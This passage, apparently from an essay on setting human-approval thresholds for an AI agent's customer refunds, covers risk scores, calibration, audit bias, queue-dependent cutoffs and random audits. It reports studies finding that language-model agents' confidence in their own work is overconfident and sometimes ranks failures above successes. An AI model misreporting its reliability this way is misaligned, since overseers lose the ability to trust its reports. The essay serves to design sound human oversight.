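If approvers review only refunds of $50 or more that involve no returned goods, they make 600 reviews a month and the firm saves about $37,100 net. The best flat threshold in the earlier table, $200, required 500 reviews and saved $34,590.

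The rule beats the flat threshold only if more than about 10% of refunds without returned goods are wrong. If the firm has overestimated that rate and it is actually 4%, the same as for other refunds, the rule would save about $31,840.

A score for each refund could separate risky cases more finely, but the agent's own confidence is a doubtful basis for that score. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested several kinds of confidence score with five language models on tool-using tasks, including retail and airline customer service. They measured how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one, where 50% is no better than chance. When the models judged their own work, the best result on the retail tasks was 71%. On the airline tasks, one version of this method ranged from 66% for one model to 23% for another, which means the second model usually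 scored its failures higher than its successes.

The gap between confidence and actual success averaged 5 percentage points for one model and set of tasks but reached 56 points elsewhere. Comparing results across repeated runs often worked better, but it requires running the agent several times on each task. No method was reliable everywhere, and Bouchard and Chauhan recommend testing a score in each deployment. None of the five models is a leading one as of late 2026, and an agent could fail the tasks for many reasons besides a wrong refund.

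*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents were consistently overconfident. It concludes that their scores can help rank cases but aren't probabilities until someone recalibrates them. Risk-weighted review multiplies probabilities by dollar amounts, so it needs recalibrated scores. If refunds with a score of 1% are really wrong 4% of the time, the agent will pay a $600 refund without review, even though a check would have gained the firm $7 on average.

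The firm can recalibrate a score by auditing refunds with similar scores and using the share that turn out to be wrong. Low risks are hard to measure this way. If 4 of 400 audited refunds are wrong, the estimate is 1%, but the plausible range is 0.4% to 2.5%, so the dollar limit could be anywhere from about $390 to $2,600. Setting limits for two or three broad groups of scores is therefore more practical than setting one for every score.

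### Explanations and unequal treatment

A fixed dollar cutoff is easier to explain than a risk score. Staff can tell a customer that every refund above $250 needs approval, without implying that they suspect the customer of fraud. If a risk score of 15% delays a $90 refund, the customer may ask why, and the approver may not know. Stripe's *How we built it* describes efforts to show businesses why Radar, its fraud detector, made a decision. Refund approvers need to see similar reasons on the screen. Limits that depend on the type of claim are a reasonable compromise, since staff can explain that missing-parcel claims have a lower limit than returns.

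Risk scores can also delay some groups of customers far more than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

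Much of the racial gap in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, arose because the IRS designed its selection model to find overclaimed credits. In simulations, a model designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind selected Black claimants for audit at a lower rate than other claimants. Those audits also found more unpaid tax, although each one cost more.

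A refund score could create a similar gap. If it rates missing-parcel claims as risky, it may flag honest customers who live in buildings where parcels are often stolen. Even if a score accurately gives claims a 15% chance of being invalid, 85% of the customers it delays have valid claims. A score trained on approvers' past refusals would also repeat their biases, so the firm should train it on audited losses. The firm should also compare how often honest customers in different areas have to wait.

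A plain dollar cutoff also affects customers unequally, because it delays refunds for people who buy expensive things, but it treats identical claims the same way. A new refund desk should probably start with a plain cutoff and add limits by type of claim once audits show large differences between the types.

### How the cutoff should respond to a backlog

Both kinds of rule treat the cost of a check as fixed, although each added review also delays everyone behind it. The model in Wang and Rachev's *Operating Imperfect AI* includes that delay. Tasks arrive at random, and software gives each one a risk score. A controller then either lets the software finish the task or sends it to a queue served by a fixed number of human experts. If the software finishes the task, the expected error cost rises with the score. If an expert handles it, the cost is a labor fee plus the congestion cost of a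 longer queue.

Let V(q) be the lowest expected future cost when q tasks are waiting or under review. Adding a task raises that cost to V(q + 1), so the controller should send it to an expert when

expected error cost ≥ labor fee + V(q + 1) − V(q)

The difference V(q + 1) − V(q) is the delay cost of one more review, including the cost it imposes on others. Wang and Rachev call it the "shadow price of capacity".

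They prove that the cutoff should stay the same or rise as the queue grows. The proof starts with V at zero and updates it repeatedly, arguing that V stays convex, so each added task raises future costs by at least as much as the one before. The right side of the rule therefore grows with the queue, and a task must be riskier to justify a review. One step isn't fully justified, because the smaller of two convex functions isn't always convex, but earlier research on queues had already established cutoffs of this kind.

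Wang and Rachev criticize earlier research for treating an expert's time as having a fixed price, but at least one earlier project did limit workloads. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) assigned fraud cases to teams of nine simulated analysts, each with limited capacity. Their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

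### When the software becomes less reliable

It is less clear how the cutoff should change when the model becomes less reliable. Each unchecked task is riskier, which is a reason to lower the cutoff and review more. But more tasks will probably need review soon, which makes the experts' time more valuable and is a reason to raise the cutoff.

Wang and Rachev prove that the cutoff should fall or stay the same if the smallest increase in error cost at any risk score is at least as large as the largest increase in the shadow price at any queue length. Their simulation probably doesn't meet this condition, because the error cost of a task with a risk score of zero doesn't increase when reliability drops. The cutoff still falls in the simulation, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

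They also identify a limit beyond which no cutoff works. Suppose a company caps the expected cost of errors in the tasks its software finishes alone. Experts must then review every task above a certain risk, and more tasks exceed that risk when the software is unreliable. If these reviews, averaged over good and bad periods, require more work than the experts can handle, the company must either break its safety rule or let the queue grow indefinitely. It can avoid both only by hiring more people or turning work away.

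The invented firm would cross that limit if its policy required approval for every refund above $25, because requests would then arrive faster than its two approvers could review them. It can't reasonably turn away customers it owes money, so it would have to hire more approvers or change the policy.

### The simulation and its flaws

Wang and Rachev tested their rule on a simulated content-moderation team that received ten tasks a minute. The software became unreliable every 20 minutes on average and stayed unreliable for about five minutes, when each error counted twice as much. They compared the full rule with a fixed cutoff and with a rule that responded only to the queue.

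| Rule | Average total cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The full rule cut costs by 55%, and a rule that responded only to the queue achieved 97% of that saving. A firm that can't detect changes in reliability might therefore still get most of the benefit.

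But the comparison has serious problems. Five experts who each finish 1.2 tasks a minute can handle 6 a minute, not the 7.5 given in the paper. According to the text, the fixed cutoff causes "massive queues", but the table lists its average queue as 0.22 tasks. A queue that short means the fixed cutoff sent only about 3% of tasks to experts.

A better fixed cutoff would have cost much less. With the stated costs and a capacity of 6 tasks a minute, the Erlang C queueing formula implies that a cutoff of 0.275 would send nearly half of the tasks to experts and cost about 22 a minute. That is less than the supposedly optimal rule's 26.05, which also appears to be a cost per minute. Even if no task had to wait for an expert, the cost would be at least 19 a minute, so adapting the cutoff could save at most about 14% over a good fixed one.

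The model also assumes that experts never make mistakes. If busy approvers miss more wrong refunds, each check prevents less loss, which is another reason to raise the threshold during a backlog. The argument for responding to a backlog is sound, but the simulation is poor evidence of how much money doing so saves.

### A backlog-dependent refund threshold

Suppose 60 more customers will join the hypothetical firm's queue before its two approvers clear it. One extra five-minute review makes each customer wait 2.5 minutes longer. If a minute of waiting costs 2 cents, the review adds $3 in waiting costs for them. Its total cost rises from $5 to $8, and the break-even amount rises from $250 to $400.

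| Customers who will join before the queue clears | Delay imposed on others | Break-even amount | Risk-weighted limit (p × A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $250 | $10 |
| 20 | $1 | $300 | $12 |
| 60 | $3 | $400 | $16 |
| 100 | $5 | $500 | $20 |

A table like this is enough to run the system, since the software only has to look up the current row. FraudFox also calculates a range of settings in advance, each with a different balance between the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation, so that managers can switch settings when the number of investigators changes.

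A threshold that rises with the backlog gives dishonest customers a reason to file on Monday mornings or during the holidays. A group could also create the backlog by filing many claims just above T. Butler and colleagues say that fraudsters look for weaknesses in a system and cluster just under its decision line. FraudFox therefore gives more weight to orders near the line when it updates its fraud model.

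Raising the cutoff is dangerous when busy periods are also riskier, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model shows. With $3 of added delay cost, a $320 refund isn't worth checking if 4% of such refunds are wrong, but it is if more than 5% are. The firm should audit refunds it pays only because the queue is long, as it should those paid on time-outs, and stop raising T if too many of them are wrong.

A fixed upper limit on the threshold reduces the losses from claims timed for busy days. If approvers review every refund above $500 regardless of the backlog, nobody can gain more than $500 per claim this way. Only 100 of the invented firm's refunds exceed $500 each month, so approvers can review them all by taking them first. The firm still needs its limits on each customer's total refunds and on total payouts.

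### Choosing the first threshold

The firm can first replay a few months of past refund requests through the agent and count how many of the agent's refunds would exceed each possible T. It should rule out any T that would send approvers more requests than they can handle in a busy week. It can then calculate the break-even amount from its own costs and a sample of audited refunds.

Starting with a threshold below the calculated amount gives the firm more data for estimating the break-even amount. With T at $100, approvers review 1,400 refunds a month. If they stop 28 wrong ones, the plausible range for the break-even amount is about $170 to $360. With T at $200, they would review 500 refunds and stop 10 wrong ones, and the range would be $140 to $460. The lower threshold costs the invented firm about $2,000 a month in net savings, which is worth paying for a month or two to get better data.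 It also limits losses if the agent performs worse with real customers than it did in the replay.

The firm can then compare two thresholds by assigning requests to them at random. If the two groups share a queue, however, a simple comparison can be biased because customers in the same queue affect one another's waits (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023, *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*).

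Suppose the invented firm tests a $50 threshold on half of its requests and a $200 threshold on the other half. Together, the two groups send 8.75 requests an hour to the same two approvers, and customers in both groups wait an average of 46 seconds. The $50 threshold would therefore appear to cause no extra waiting. But if the firm used $50 for every request, the mean wait would be 3.2 minutes, compared with three seconds if it used $200 for every request.

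One remedy is a switchback experiment, in which the firm alternates the threshold for the whole system, for instance using $50 on some days and $200 on others. The firm should give each threshold the same mix of weekdays and exclude the hours after each switch until approvers have cleared the requests made under the previous threshold. Li and colleagues show that modeling the queue can make the results more precise. They also offer a way to randomize individual customers and correct for the shared queue, but they developed it for small price changes, so a firm would have to adapt it.

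Changing the threshold for everyone from day to day is a poor way to measure lost customers, because the same person may be subject to both thresholds. To measure the effect on later purchases, the firm should keep each customer on one threshold for several months. It can use the switchback results to assess waiting times and staffing.

### Random checks below the threshold

Once T is in place, the firm needs to keep auditing a small random share of the refunds below it. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes the reverse problem at Stripe, which can't learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Stripe therefore lets a few of these payments through at random. It records each one's probability of getting through and weights the outcome by 1 divided by that probability, so a payment with a 5% chance of getting through stands for 20 similar ones.

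Manapat also recommends concentrating the tests near the cutoff. With T at $200, the invented firm might audit refunds at these rates:

| Refund size | Refunds a month | Share audited | Audits | Refunds each audit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 7,000 | 0.5% | 35 | 200 |
| $50 to $100 | 1,600 | 2.5% | 40 | 40 |
| $100 to $200 | 900 | 10% | 90 | 10 |

If auditors find one, two and four wrong refunds in these bands, the firm can estimate that 200 + 80 + 40 = 320 of its 9,500 unchecked refunds were wrong, or 3.4%. The unweighted audit results would give 4.2%. The estimate for refunds up to $50 depends on a single case and could easily be far off, but those refunds are far below T. If each audit costs as much as a review, the program costs about $500 a month.

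The firm can test a new threshold against the same records before using it. If it is considering a T of $150, it can use the audited refunds between $150 and $200 to estimate how much approvers would have saved. But it should allow time for evidence to arrive, because cardholders can take weeks or months to report fraud. For this reason, Stripe left out roughly the latest two months of payments when it trained a model.

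The IRS also uses both random and targeted audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), random audits help it estimate how much tax goes unreported, and targeted audits help it collect from people who owe. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, but auditing AI-issued refunds after payment avoids most of that burden. Random audits can also expose unequal treatment. Elzayn and colleagues could simulate other ways of selecting taxpayers because they had data from nearly 72,000 random audits.

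### When to recalculate

A new version of the agent's model is a reason to measure p again, even if the vendor reports better test scores. The firm can replay the same past requests through both versions and compare the refunds they grant. It might also lower T from $200 to $100 for the first few weeks, which would cost the invented firm about $500 a week. If the update arrives during the holidays, approvers may not have time for the extra reviews, and delaying it may be cheaper.

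Model updates can also break a risk-weighted rule by changing the scores. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes adjusting each new version's scores so that a given cutoff always flags the same share of legitimate cases. This requires only legitimate cases, which are plentiful. If the cutoff should flag 1% of them, measuring that share to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 6,400 cases.

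In a test on card payments, the actual share was within 2.3% of the target for targets from 0.1% to 10%. Such an adjustment would keep a refund desk's workload fairly steady after an update, since nearly all the refunds it reviews are valid. The adjustment wouldn't show whether the flagged refunds are still risky enough to be worth checking, so the firm would still need its audits.

Between updates, a control chart can show that risk estimates have gone out of date. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes one that detects when the rate of actual events no longer matches the predicted probabilities. Someone still has to decide how large a change must be to matter. In the earlier invented example, leaving T unchanged after p doubled cost the firm only $540 a month, so it can safely ignore small changes.

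The firm should run a new replay when its refund policy changes, because the change affects both which requests the agent should grant and which mistakes it can make. With a longer return window, for instance, some refunds that used to be wrong become correct. The firm should also recalculate T if approvers' wages or review times change, or if it starts recovering more of the goods.

Higher shop prices can push a refund over the threshold even if the chance of error hasn't changed. If a $240 lamp goes up to $264, for example, its refund will cross a $250 threshold. The firm shouldn't raise T automatically, because each wrong refund also costs more. If wages and delay costs rise by the same 10% as prices, the break-even amount rises to $275 and the lamp stays below it. If only prices rise, the break-even amount stays at $250, and the firm should expect more refunds to need approval.
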